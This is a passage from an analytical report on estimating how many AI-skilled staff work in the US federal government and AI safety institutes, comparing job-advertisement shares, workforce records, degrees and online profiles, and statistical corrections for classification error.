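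NSF's 7,434 civilians come to 0.34 percent of the federal civilian workforce. This matches the OECD figure for AI's share of employment, but it doesn't show that the government roughly keeps pace with the private sector, because the two studies searched different collections of advertisements for different terms. The OECD figure is also for 2019, while the federal one uses advertisements from 2022 and 2023, and AI's share of employment was rising quickly. It is unclear how quickly. Green and Lamby's summary says the share almost tripled in less than a decade, but NSF's account of their results says it rose from 0.07 percent in 2011 to 0.34 percent in 2019, nearly a fivefold increase.

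The OECD work shows why the weighting matters. In 2019, about 0.7 percent of American job postings listed an AI skill, roughly double the estimated share of workers who had one. Technical jobs, such as software engineering, probably make up a larger share of online vacancies than of employment. Treating the share of AI advertisements as the share of AI workers could therefore overstate the number of AI workers by a factor of two, even with a perfect list of terms.

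Estimates of the share of job advertisements that are AI-related also differ. *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* (2023) puts it at under 1 percent between 2019 and 2022. Stanford University's AI Index, which counted any advertisement that listed at least one AI skill, puts it at 2 percent in the United States in 2022.

### False matches and missed matches

NSF chose its terms to keep out irrelevant advertisements, and accepted that it would miss some relevant ones. An advertisement for an "AI safety researcher" would not match unless it also spelled out "artificial intelligence" or used another term on the list. Federal advertisements also tend to describe jobs in general language, with few technical terms to search for. According to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, some recent advertisements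 for jobs meant to speed up the use of AI did not mention AI or technology, so no list of technical terms would find them.

In the OECD study, Green and Lamby checked the estimates from lists of AI skills against a statistical classifier, which needs no list because it weighs the skills in a posting by how strongly each is associated with AI. The two methods produced similar estimates. The exact list may therefore matter little for a whole economy, where there are millions of postings full of specific skills. The result is less reassuring for a government that describes jobs in general terms.

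An analyst can reduce false matches by requiring two AI skills instead of one. NSF did so in a separate analysis of advertisements from Lightcast, a company that collects job postings and labels them with skills. But the list of core AI skills included "regression analysis", "time series" and "data mining", so an advertisement for an economist who can do regressions on time series would qualify. Among federal AI advertisements that asked for a bachelor's degree, 23 percent did not list machine learning. The most common job titles included data scientist, program manager, medical imaging scientist and photogrammetrist (someone who takes measurements from photographs). Some of these jobs may well involve computer vision. None of the ten most common titles at any degree level was for a job testing or evaluating AI.

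NSF reports that both searches found on the order of 1,000 federal AI advertisements a year, but the Lightcast advertisements it breaks down by degree requirement total only 2,590 over almost six years, or about 440 a year. The searches therefore agree only loosely, which is weak evidence that the choice between one term and two makes little difference.

Stock phrases are a bigger problem for the one-term search because the term can appear anywhere in the text. If an agency's standard description of itself mentions artificial intelligence, every job it advertises counts as an AI job. A standard warning to applicants not to write their answers with a large language model would have the same effect. If one advertisement in a thousand matched by accident, and these were spread evenly, they would account for about 2,200 of the 7,434 civilians in NSF's estimate and almost a third of the 291 in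 program analysis. NSF checked its keywords, but it acknowledges that the assumption linking keywords to AI jobs is hard to validate.

### Jobs that never appear on USAJOBS

Agencies fill some jobs without advertising them publicly. USAJOBS lacks most "excepted service" positions, which fall outside the normal competitive hiring rules, along with military ones. Agencies also bring in specialists through fellowships and similar programs. In April 2024, the White House expected 94 AI hires to come through technology talent programs such as the U.S. Digital Corps and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). That is a large number compared with the roughly 150 AI hires officials had reported by then.

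This only biases the formula if AI jobs go unadvertised more often than other jobs in the same series, which may well be the case. Brookings found that nearly 33 percent of AI advertisements used expedited hiring, compared with 17 percent of other technical ones. Agencies in a hurry to hire AI staff probably also use routes that need no advertisement more often. A small specialist body can be missing from the data altogether. For example, CAISSI's careers page lists no open posts, but that doesn't show how many people already work there.

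Counts of federal agencies' advertisements also leave out contractors, some of whom work at federally funded research and development centers. These centers, which include the national laboratories, do long-term research for the government but mostly do not employ civil servants. NSF found more than 3,000 AI advertisements a year from the centers and the organisations that run them, about three times as many as from federal agencies. AI jobs made up 3.8 percent of their advertisements, and NSF applied that share to roughly 150,000 staff to estimate that 5,700 were AI professionals.

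That calculation is cruder than the one for federal employees, because it uses a single share for every occupation. Weighting by occupation roughly halved the American figure in the OECD study. If weighting had the same effect here, the centers would have closer to 3,000 AI professionals. Even so, a count of government technical staff that leaves them out could miss a substantial source of expertise.

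Neither figure includes ordinary companies that build AI systems for agencies. Brookings looked at about 1,600 government uses of AI for which agencies had recorded the developer. Contractors had built or helped to build around 63 percent of them, and 72 percent of those in full use. An agency that has contractors build its systems has less reason to advertise for AI engineers, but it still needs someone who can judge the contractors' work.

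### Advertisements that do not correspond to one job

About 10 percent of the AI advertisements in NSF's data had been cancelled. An agency might have changed its mind, found nobody suitable, rewritten the advertisement or filled the job another way. NSF kept the cancelled advertisements in its data and assumed that each advertisement represented about one job.

The formula depends on a ratio, so cancellations change the share only if agencies cancel AI advertisements at a different rate from others. The 10 percent figure covers only AI advertisements, so it does not show whether the rates differ.

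The number of hires per advertisement is probably a more serious problem. A single advertisement can fill several jobs, and the records often describe the number of openings only as "few" or "many". Suppose an agency places ten IT advertisements, one for a machine-learning engineer and nine for help-desk staff, and hires one engineer and five people from each help-desk advertisement. AI jobs make up 10 percent of the advertisements but 2 percent of the 46 hires. If large recruitment rounds are mostly for routine jobs, NSF's method overstates the number of AI staff in big series such as IT management.

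### Hiring after 2023

NSF collected its data just before the White House's hiring push of October 2023, so its estimate also leaves out the people hired as a result. The increase appears in Brookings's count of technical job advertisements that explicitly mentioned AI, which rose from none in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8 percent of all technical advertisements. Since 2016, just over 1,600 of more than 56,000 technical advertisements have mentioned AI, or slightly under 3 percent.

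These counts are well below NSF's roughly 1,000 a year, probably mainly because Brookings searched only technical jobs, while NSF searched every job series. Different search terms may also have contributed.

Brookings did not convert its share into a number of employees, and the trend shows that such an estimate could be badly wrong. Applying the 2024 share to all technical staff would mean assuming that 8 percent of the people hired in 2016 had AI skills, although none of that year's advertisements asked for them. Some of those people will have learned machine learning since, but the advertisements don't show how many.

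In January 2025, the president froze most civilian hiring, with exemptions that included immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. By June 2026, the administration had extended the freeze indefinitely. Brookings reported in April 2026 that it had found only 160 advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, about half as many as in 2024 alone.

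During a hiring freeze, the mix of advertisements reflects the exemptions more than the workforce. If an agency can recruit only guards and inspectors, the AI share of its advertisements falls to zero even though its AI staff remain. The share rises sharply if AI posts are among the few exemptions, even if nobody has joined. The Social Security Administration, with an average workforce of nearly 54,000, hired 91 people in 2025. An AI share based on so few jobs would give almost no information about its existing staff.

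### Why the 2023 estimate is out of date

The headcounts in the formula have changed as much as the advertisements. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 of the 24 largest agencies during 2025. About 378,000 civilian employees left and 127,000 joined, reducing total staff from 2.27 million to 2.01 million, or 11.3 percent. The total was down only 3 percent in June. Most of the decline came late in the year, when people who had accepted an offer to resign with months of paid leave left.

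The losses varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one agency. Homeland Security shrank by 1 percent and the Education Department by 46 percent. The General Services Administration, which helps other agencies with technology, lost 37 percent of its staff, and NSF lost almost a third.

The Commerce Department, where CAISI is based, shrank by 15 percent. Its hiring in the second half of 2025 did little to replace technical staff. Of the 2,747 people it hired, 1,971 were clerical workers. It hired 612 people in professional occupations, which include computer science and data science, and lost 1,512. In administrative occupations, which include IT management, it hired 68 and lost 1,028. GAO's figures do not show how many of these people worked on AI or tested it.

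There is no good reason to think that AI staff left at the government-wide average rate, and other rates give quite different results. Applying the government-wide rates of hiring and departure to NSF's estimate of 7,434 civilians leaves about 6,560. NASA's rates, with departures at 29 percent of the workforce and hires at less than 3 percent, leave about 5,500, and Homeland Security's leave almost 7,400. None of these calculations includes the people hired in late 2023 and 2024, and all of them carry forward any errors in the original estimate.

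AI staff may have been especially vulnerable. Brookings points out that many had joined less than a year before the cuts and were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss, but it could not establish how many had left. Dismissals of this kind seem to have been a small part of the total. According to GAO, employees on probation or in a trial period accounted for under 2 percent of departures across the 22 agencies, and about 83 percent of those who left had retired or resigned. If AI specialists left in unusually large numbers, it may have been mainly because they had good offers elsewhere.

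Using the same advertisement shares, NSF estimated that about 600 AI workers a year were joining the government's civilian workforce outside intelligence and about 280 were leaving. Far more people are now leaving the government as a whole than joining it, so the number of AI workers is probably now falling.

### Updating the estimate with OPM's new data

Updating the calculation is easier than it was in 2023. In January 2026, OPM replaced FedScope, the database that NSF had used, with a new site for federal workforce data, as MeriTalk reported. The site provides monthly figures on employment, hiring and departures by agency and occupational series. OPM's *Data Downloads* page offers records for individual employees, without their names and with some fields removed for sensitive jobs. As of November 2026, the latest records were from September.

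According to OPM's *Release Notes* (2026), researchers have been able to retrieve the data automatically since July, and the site has updated its recruitment data daily since October. An analyst could therefore rerun NSF's calculation with current headcounts and advertisements. It may be more useful to see how many people at each agency have joined and left the occupational series where AI staff are most common. For instance, heavy losses of computer scientists at Commerce would be a warning sign even without an exact count of AI staff.

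The site's hiring records go back to January 2010, which also makes a better version of the formula possible. An analyst could apply each year's advertisement share only to the people hired that year, then subtract an estimate of those who have since left. This would avoid crediting people hired in 2016 with the skills agencies asked for in 2024. It would also limit the effect of the freeze, because an unusual mix of advertisements in 2025 would affect only the few people hired that year. The method would still miss employees who learned machine learning on the job, and it would need old advertisements as well as current ones.

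When OPM first published its June 2026 data, about 83,000 Defense Department records were missing because the department had changed how it processed them. OPM had added them all by October. The original file makes the department's civilian staff appear to have fallen by about 12 percent, slightly more than it actually fell in all of 2025.

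## Counting from degrees, certificates and online profiles

Employees' degrees, certificates and career histories provide a direct count of an agency's current technical staff. Job advertisements describe the people it hopes to recruit, so estimating current staff from them requires assuming that existing staff resemble the latest recruits.

An employer with good personnel records can search them for, say, everyone with a master's degree or doctorate in computer science. Outsiders rarely see those records, so they use online profiles instead. They collect the LinkedIn pages of people who name an agency as their employer, or buy a standardised data set from a company such as Lightcast or Revelio Labs. They then search the profiles for AI skills, previous jobs at AI companies or research publications.

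### Education as a measure of state capacity

The idea is much older than AI. The German sociologist Max Weber included selection for technical qualifications in his classic description of modern bureaucracy, and political scientists still judge a government's capability by its officials' education. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, calls the education and professionalisation of officials a "critical measure of capacity". One of his examples is the United States in the Progressive Era, when university-trained agronomists, engineers and economists replaced political appointees. Another is central banks in developing countries, which he thinks are far better run than before the debt crises of the 1980s, partly because their staff are more professional.

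Fukuyama also values professional training because it teaches people to put their profession and the public ahead of themselves, so governments can trust them with decisions that are hard to check. That argument is less convincing for machine-learning engineers than for doctors, because the engineers don't have a licence that they could lose for misconduct.

Degrees are convenient to count because employers often record them and universities can confirm them. They are also easier to compare across countries than job titles or occupation codes, since a doctorate means roughly the same thing in London, Brussels and Washington.

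Fukuyama doubts that hiring on merit is a sufficient measure, because it does not show whether officials' skills "will be renewed" as technology changes. This is a bigger problem for AI than for central banking, where an economist who trained twenty years ago still knows most of what the job requires. He would also prefer separate figures for each major agency, because a national average hides what Brazilians call "islands of excellence". He cites Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor, who measured capacity in more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies. An AI testing institute with a hundred specialists would make no visible difference to the average education of a national civil service.

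Some scholars don't accept staff qualifications as a measure of capacity. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* describes a split among scholars after Fukuyama's essay, in which critics such as Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman preferred to measure what governments produce.

### What degrees federal AI staff hold

NSF used Lightcast's summary statistics on the profiles of federal employees with AI skills to find out what those employees had studied. Most had at least a bachelor's degree. The most common fields were engineering, computer and information science, mathematics and statistics, and business (including management and marketing). NSF took this variety as a sign that people learn AI skills in many kinds of degree programs, on their own, or at work.

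The business graduates show how hard it is to choose which degrees to count. Excluding business degrees would miss some people with AI skills, but including them would add many managers and purchasing officers who have none. The degree also doesn't show whether someone builds models or manages the budget of a team that does. Graduates are probably more likely than other workers to keep a detailed online profile, so estimates based on profiles may overstate the share of AI staff who have degrees.

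NSF also interviewed 22 people who knew about AI work at federal agencies and federally funded research centers. Defence and intelligence organisations had hired AI staff at every degree level, though one interviewee thought a bachelor's degree was necessary, ideally with some linear algebra and statistics. At civilian agencies, one interviewee found a minimum education requirement helpful but would consider people from short "bootcamp" courses for junior jobs. Another thought an agency needed some staff with doctoral-level knowledge to judge the strengths and weaknesses of different AI tools, a task similar to overseeing frontier AI.

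Doctorates mattered most at research laboratories such as Oak Ridge and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where interviewees estimated that between 25 and 70 percent of AI staff had one. NSF warns that the interviews are not representative. Even if each estimate is right for its laboratory, the range is too wide to convert a count of doctorates into a count of AI staff. A laboratory with 40 AI staff who hold doctorates could have between 57 and 160 AI staff in total.

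The minimum degrees listed in job advertisements may be a poor indicator of the degrees that successful applicants have. Of the 2,590 federal AI advertisements that NSF sorted by minimum degree, 76 percent required a bachelor's, 9 percent a master's and 15 percent a doctorate or professional degree. Yet NSF also estimated that about half of federal AI openings were for people who had just finished a master's.

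### Skills that people learn after graduating

Many senior engineers left university before anyone was testing large language models for dangerous capabilities. If an agency records qualifications only at hiring, its files may show an engineer's 2012 physics degree but nothing they have learned since.

British employers still rely heavily on degrees, according to Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), which the consultancy carried out for the UK's technology department. The survey reports master's degrees at 84 percent of organisations, up from 77 percent in 2020, and doctorates at 53 percent, about the same as in 2020. It sometimes describes these as degrees that AI staff hold and sometimes as degrees that employers want.

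These are also percentages of organisations, so a company with one doctorate among its staff counts the same as a company with fifty. The doctorate figure of 53 percent therefore can't be compared with the 25 to 70 percent at American laboratories, which is a share of people. Apprentices made up only 3 percent of AI staff, but the survey's own summary mistakenly gives them as 19 percent of AI hires. The 19 percent is the share of organisations that had taken on apprentices for AI roles.

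Other answers in the survey suggest that a lot of the learning happens at work. Experienced professionals who were new to AI filled 35 percent of AI roles, almost as many as graduates did (36 percent). More organisations trained their AI staff informally (88 percent) than through formal courses (52 percent). Many applicants evidently had the right degree but lacked the experience or skills for the job. Of the 64 respondents who explained why they had struggled to fill vacancies, 20 blamed a lack of work experience and 19 a lack of technical skills, but only five blamed a lack of qualifications.

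The survey is weak evidence about governments. Only 119 of the 3,940 organisations that Gardiner & Theobald contacted replied, and 93 percent of those were small or medium-sized businesses. Two-thirds were developing AI products to sell. A regulator with slower hiring and fixed grades might well rely on degrees more than the respondents do.

Counting only AI degrees would miss even more people. In the survey, 76 percent of organisations had someone with a computer science qualification, but only 46 percent had someone with a qualification specifically in AI. Some had staff with qualifications in physical sciences (40 percent) or social sciences (37 percent). An institute that tests whether models can help make biological weapons needs biologists, and a search for computing degrees would miss them.

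Certificates are usually more recent than degrees but can be just as hard to interpret. Some of Gardiner & Theobald's interviewees mentioned courses from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A certificate might show that someone can build an AI system or only that they can use one company's products, depending on the course.

### OPM's 2026 standard for IT jobs

In April 2026, OPM changed how people qualify for jobs in the 2210 IT series, to which NSF attributed more AI staff than to any other series it listed. *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) quotes OPM director Kupor as writing that a formal assessment, rather than a bachelor's degree or a minimum amount of experience, would now determine an applicant's "fitness for the job".

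A degree was never compulsory, so the change is smaller than the headline suggests. Under OPM's *Information Technology (IT) Management Series, 2210 (Alternative A)*, the standard that covered most of these jobs, applicants could qualify through either education or experience. OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* on a 2020 executive order also notes that federal law already barred minimum education requirements for most competitive civil-service jobs. However, according to OPM's guidance on the change, agencies could rely on a bachelor's degree and a self-assessment questionnaire under the old system, even when hiring a senior cybersecurity specialist.

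OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210* replaces this with a list of competencies for each grade from GS-9 upwards. Applicants must reach a set level in each, on a scale from 1 (awareness) to 5 (expert), and agencies can test them with work samples, structured interviews or job-knowledge tests. The competencies at GS-9 are attention to detail, customer service, interpersonal skills, reasoning and teamwork, and GS-11 adds "technical competence". None of them is specific to AI, because OPM leaves each agency to choose the technical skills it needs and the level applicants must reach in them.

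A good work sample would be much better evidence of someone's ability to evaluate a model than a degree would. An agency could give applicants a flawed safety evaluation and ask them to find the errors. But another agency might test its IT staff on network maintenance, and both sets of recruits would have met the same standard. The standard requires agencies to document why a job needs certain competencies, but it creates no central record of who has demonstrated which ones. The government may choose better people this way but leave outsiders with less to count.

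OPM still lets applicants qualify with a professional certificate or a substantial record of publications. Under the standard, education can't substitute for showing the competencies, but OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard Information Technology Management Series, 2210 Frequently Asked Questions* allows it as "a proxy for specialized experience". This probably means that a degree can count towards the separate experience requirement but can't exempt applicants from the assessment. According to the same document, computer science, series 1550, keeps its minimum college coursework.

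Degrees will therefore remain a fair guide to what federal computer scientists have studied, but will gradually become a worse one for IT specialists. Kupor defended the change by citing Edward Coristine, a Department of Government Efficiency member who had dropped out of university and whom Kupor considers a "world-class software developer". A count of computing degrees would miss him. If the share of IT specialists with degrees falls after April 2026, that may reflect the new rules rather than a loss of skill, so comparisons across that date will need care. The same problem could arise in other series as OPM rewrites their standards.

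### What online profiles add, and whom they miss

Online profiles include a career history, which degrees and occupation codes lack. Someone who spent three years testing models at an AI company very probably knows how to test models, whatever they studied. Profiles also show when people change employers, so researchers can use them to count how many people join or leave an employer, as well as how many work there.

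CSET has used both official statistics and employee profiles to count AI workers. For its *US AI Workforce Brief*, which produced the figure of 14 million workers, CSET chose Census data because they were more comprehensive than sources such as LinkedIn. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* covers only people who "design, train, fine-tune, scale, and deploy" AI systems. Census data can't single them out, so CSET estimated their number from employee profiles. This newer definition may leave out government evaluators who test other people's models, since they may do none of those five things.

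Missing profiles probably cause the most serious bias for this purpose. People who work in intelligence or on classified systems often say little about their jobs online, and AI safety institutes recruit from those backgrounds. Suppose an institute employs 50 machine-learning engineers and 50 security specialists, and 80 percent of the engineers have usable profiles but only 40 percent of the security specialists do. An analyst relying on profiles would count 60 staff instead of 100 and conclude that two-thirds are engineers, when only half are.

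People write their own online profiles, usually to impress employers. "AI skills" on a profile can mean training neural networks or using a chatbot to draft reports. In Gardiner & Theobald's survey, 56 percent of employees at the responding organisations used AI as a core part of their job, including people who only used tools that others had built. Some people forget to update their profiles after leaving a job, which inflates the count of current staff. Others name only the parent department of their institute, so a search for the institute would miss them.

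Data companies can introduce further errors. NSF warns that Lightcast's sample may be unrepresentative, that records vary in detail, and that the company can make mistakes when converting free text into standard categories.

An agency could catch some errors in a count of online profiles by comparing the profiles with its payroll. This would identify staff who have no profile and people who have left but still list the agency as their employer. Payroll data would not show whether someone who lists "machine learning" has that skill, so the agency would also need to test a sample of its staff or ask colleagues who know their work.

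### Profiles of staff at AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office

No published study appears to use online profiles to establish who works at UK AISI, its American counterpart or the EU AI Office. The closest is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a LessWrong forum post that estimates how many people work on AI safety across many organisations. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's published work, then made "an intuitive guess". After publication, a reader noticed that the data listed Apart Research twice, with 10 full-time equivalents in one row and 40 in the other, and the author removed the duplicate. An error like this matters less in a total for the whole field than it would in a count for a single institute.

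Most other evidence is about well-known recruits. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) cites the American institute's hiring of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, and the British institute's hiring of Geoffrey Irving, known for work on AI safety through debate. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names recruits to the Office's safety unit from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. It also identifies, from public LinkedIn posts, at least two people who moved from the Office to UK AISI in 2025. The hires show that governments can attract some excellent researchers, but organisations publicise their most impressive recruits, so these examples are a poor guide to the rest of the staff.

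Official descriptions cover more people in less detail. UK AISI says its technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs" but gives no breakdown. A member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen replied that most staff in the AI Office's safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Cybersecurity experience is useful for red-teaming and for judging whether a company protects its models from theft, but less useful for deciding whether a biology evaluation is sound.

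A UK AISI job advertisement describes research scientists as typically having "a strong publication record" and research engineers as building the systems that make large experiments possible. A search for publications would therefore probably find the scientists more easily than the engineers.

At the AI Office, lawyers would be easier to identify from their degrees than technology specialists. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call for enforcement staff, requires legal officers to have a law degree. For technology specialists, it lists ten kinds of expertise, including model evaluation, AI security and computing hardware, but doesn't specify a degree subject for any of them.

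## Comparing the three methods and correcting their errors

Estimates of the share of American workers who work on AI differ by a factor of 25. *The U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus and Mutis 2021), written for CSET, put it at about 9 percent by counting everyone in 54 occupations. The OECD study, as quoted by NSF, put it at 0.36 percent by scaling each occupation by its share of AI job advertisements.

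Nearly all of the gap comes from the studies' different definitions. Both took their employment figures from large government household surveys, for 2018 and 2019, so they started with similar numbers of people in each occupation. But only a third of CSET's 14 million workers were in core technical occupations such as software development. These core occupations made up 3 percent of employment. The other workers were in occupations whose members could move into technical AI work after a little training, or in supporting occupations such as project management, legal compliance and marketing. Counting only the core technical occupations reduces the ratio from 25 to about eight.

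Counting whole occupations accounts for the rest. Green and Lamby found that 4.9 percent of advertisements for software developers listed AI skills, so counting every developer gives a total about 20 times as high as counting only that share. They describe CSET's figure as an upper bound on the number of people who could work on AI.

In June 2026, CSET applied its old definition and a much narrower one to the same data. The old definition gave nearly 28 million workers, more than 50 times as many as the new one, which included only people who help develop AI systems and gave about 519,000, or 0.3 percent of the workforce. Changing the data had a much smaller effect. The old definition had given 14 million workers when CSET applied it to Census figures for 2018, and the doubling since then is probably due partly to eight years of growth and partly to the change of source.

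The OECD's 0.36 percent and CSET's 0.3 percent are seven years apart and count different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. Both estimates also depend on existing staff resembling the people employers advertise for. Green and Lamby write that nobody has verified this, though they cite research showing that the education American employers ask for matches what workers in the same occupations have. CSET acknowledges that the assumption is untested for AI jobs.

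### Counting the federal series with the most AI work

Counting everyone in a few federal occupational series has the same problem and also misses most AI staff. The table compares three such counts with NSF's advertisement-based estimate of 7,434 civilian AI staff, treating that estimate as correct.

| Series counted | Employees | AI staff among them | AI staff as a share of those counted | Share of all AI staff found |
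|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science, computer science and three series in mathematics and statistics | 15,644 | 1,685 | 11% | 23% |
| The same, plus IT management | 109,021 | 2,972 | 2.7% | 40% |
| The same, plus program analysis and miscellaneous administration | 304,139 | 3,543 | 1.2% | 48% |

The smallest count comes closest to the right total, at about twice NSF's estimate, but mostly because its two errors partly offset each other. Nine in ten of the people it includes do not work on AI, and it misses the more than three-quarters of AI staff who are in other series. Adding the three big series brings in 288,000 more employees, fewer than 1,900 of whom are AI staff.

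Even the data science series can't safely be counted whole, because many data scientists probably do work other than AI development. Fewer than half of federal advertisements for data scientists contained an AI term, and vague wording may not be the main reason. CSET, whose software takes account of the duties in each advertisement, classed only 52 percent of American data scientist jobs since 2010 as AI development.

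### Why rare skills are hard to count

NSF's estimate amounts to 0.34 percent of 2.19 million federal civilian employees. When a group is that small, a method that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a list made up mostly of mistakes. Suppose a method has 80 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, so it finds four in five AI workers and wrongly flags one in a hundred other employees:

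- Of the 7,434 AI workers, it flags about 5,900.
- Of the other 2,183,927 employees, it flags about 21,800.
- The list therefore has about 27,800 names, and only 21 percent of them are AI workers.

The method classifies almost 99 percent of employees correctly, but its count of AI staff is nearly four times too high. If 30 percent of the workforce worked on AI, about 97 percent of the people it flagged would be AI staff.

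Frontier-model evaluators are rarer still. If the federal government had 200 of them, the same method would correctly flag 160, but it would also wrongly flag almost 22,000 other people. For even half of those flagged to be evaluators, the method would need a specificity of about 99.993 percent. Starting with a body that does this work would be far easier. In an institute with 200 staff, 100 of them evaluators, the method would flag about 81 people, only one of them wrongly.

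### The standard correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they screen a population for a rare disease. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gives a correction.

For a count of AI staff, the flagged share of the workforce consists of the AI workers the method finds and the other employees it flags by mistake:

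flagged share = (true share × sensitivity) + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, 27,800 people are 1.268 percent of the workforce. The top of the fraction is 0.01268 + 0.99 − 1, or 0.00268, and the bottom is 0.80 + 0.99 − 1, or 0.79. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.34 percent, the right answer. The correction fixes only the total, so it cannot show which 5,900 of the 27,800 names are AI workers or identify the 1,500 whom the method missed.

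It also depends heavily on knowing the specificity. The next table changes only the assumed specificity, with the number of flagged employees fixed at 27,800 and the sensitivity at 80 percent.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected number of AI workers |
|---|---|
| 98.7% | −890 |
| 98.8% | 1,890 |
| 98.9% | 4,670 |
| 99.0% (correct) | 7,430 |
| 99.1% | 10,200 |
| 99.5% | 21,200 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate by nearly 2,800 people, while assuming a sensitivity of 70 or 90 percent instead of 80 changes it by only about 1,000.

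A negative number of workers is at least an obvious warning. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* explains that a negative estimate means the assumed error rates do not fit the data. This happens whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed share of false matches. Bristol Vaccine Centre, which provides software for the correction, warns that exact error rates are very hard to obtain. An assumed specificity of 99.5 percent would be just as wrong as one of 98.5 percent, but it would give a believable figure of 21,200, so the error might go unnoticed.

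The advertisement searches by NSF and CSET must have higher specificity than the method in the example, because each found an AI share of about 0.3 percent and false matches cannot have been more common than that. Even within that limit, if NSF's search had 80 percent sensitivity, the corrected federal total would be about 9,300 with perfect specificity and zero with 99.66 percent specificity. Zero is absurd, but without a measured error rate it is hard to say which figure in between is right.

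### How to measure the error rates

CSET did measure error rates for the software that classifies its advertisements. Its experts labelled 108 advertisements by hand and compared their labels with the software's. The software found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and correctly left out 56 of the 63 others, for a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 89 percent. (CSET's published results give the sizes of the two groups the wrong way round, but the rates fit only this split.)

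These rates cannot correct CSET's national figures. The software classed 1.6 million of 485 million advertisements as AI development jobs. Putting that share into the formula with a specificity of 89 percent gives a true share of minus 13 percent, which is impossible. This is probably because CSET deliberately included many advertisements that mentioned AI in its test, and these are the hardest to classify. The software probably makes far fewer mistakes with advertisements for nurses or lorry drivers, but the test was not designed to measure that error rate.

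To estimate error rates for a whole workforce, an auditor would draw one random sample from the staff the method flagged and another from everyone else. Experts would then interview those people or review their work. They might ask someone whose job is supposedly model evaluation to go through a test that person had designed and explain why its results should be believed. Two experts could judge some cases separately so that the auditor can see how often they disagree.

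With both samples, the auditor can estimate the total without the correction formula:

AI workers = (flagged staff × share confirmed) + (unflagged staff × share found to be AI workers)

The first half is fairly easy to estimate. If experts reviewed 400 of the 27,800 flagged staff and confirmed 21 percent, the list would contain about 5,900 AI workers, give or take 1,100.

The second half is much harder because the 1,500 AI workers whom the method missed are scattered among 2.16 million employees, or about one in every 1,450. A random sample of 1,000 would have an even chance of including none, and a sample with none would still be compatible with as many as 6,500 missed AI workers. It would be better to sample heavily where AI workers are likely, such as in research laboratories and engineering offices, and lightly elsewhere, then weight the results to represent the whole workforce.

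Green and Lamby say the preferred way to train software that classifies job advertisements is to review random samples by hand, but they considered this too laborious for more than a few countries. Instead, they treated every advertisement that listed "machine learning" as an AI job.

### Existing audits and their cost

The closest thing to such an audit is a check of cybersecurity role codes that GAO published in 2019. GAO examined 120 IT positions, 20 at each of six agencies, and found that 63 had codes that did not match their written descriptions. Defense Daily reported that the codes matched for 11 of the 20 positions at the Defense Department and 10 of the 20 at Homeland Security. Yet by then agencies had assigned codes to more than 99 percent of the filled positions in their entire workforce. An agency that reports it has coded all its AI roles may therefore still have many of them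 wrong.

Twenty positions are too few to compare agencies, because a result of 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 30 to 70 percent. A position whose code matched an outdated description would also have passed.

Federal agencies already have a procedure, the desk audit, for checking a job beyond its written description. A classification specialist interviews the employee, and usually the supervisor, about the employee's work to check that the job has the right title, series and grade. Agencies mostly use desk audits to settle questions of grade and pay, so the specialist checks what the duties are, not how well the employee performs them. An audit of AI staff would also need a technical expert to take part in the interviews.

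There appears to be no published figure for the cost of a desk audit. As a rough guide, if each review took two days of staff time, including preparation and writing up, reviewing 400 flagged and 1,000 unflagged employees would take 2,800 working days, or about 12 years of one person's time. Reviewing everyone on the list of 27,800 would take about 240 years. A government could afford the smaller review but would have trouble finding reviewers, because the people best able to judge a model evaluator are other model evaluators, who would have to stop testing models to do it.

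### Strengths and weaknesses

The table compares the three methods on six criteria. The ratings are judgements based on how each method works, since nobody has tried all three on the same group of staff.

| | Tasks and work roles | Job advertisements | Degrees and online profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Slow to set up, because coding takes years; afterwards as current as personnel files | Very fast, but hiring freezes and fashions distort the results | Degrees date quickly; profiles depend on people updating them |
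| Cost | High, since managers must assess every position | Low for public advertisements; commercial data cost more | Low if the employer records degrees; moderate for purchased profiles |
| Comparability across countries | Poor, because each country defines its own roles | Fair, but word lists need translating and coverage varies | Good for degrees; weaker for profiles, whose use varies |
| Coverage of contractors | Usually none | Partial, and mixed with contractors' private work | Partial, if people name the agency they work for |
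| Ease of manipulation | Easy: an agency can recode existing staff | Easy: an agency can add AI terms to its advertisements | Hard for degrees, easy for profiles |
| Telling frontier evaluation from general data work | Good if a specific role exists and managers apply it correctly | Poor by keyword; fair if someone reads each advertisement | Poor from degrees; fair from career histories and publications |

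Job advertisements are a fast source of data partly because they record what employers want at the moment, which can change quickly. In an April 2026 comparison of methods, CSET warned that a jump in mentions of generative AI may reflect short-lived enthusiasm. Some advertisements are for "ghost jobs" that the employer does not intend to fill, and others copy their requirements from a template. Companies that sell advertisement data often do not disclose how many errors their software makes, so customers cannot correct for them.

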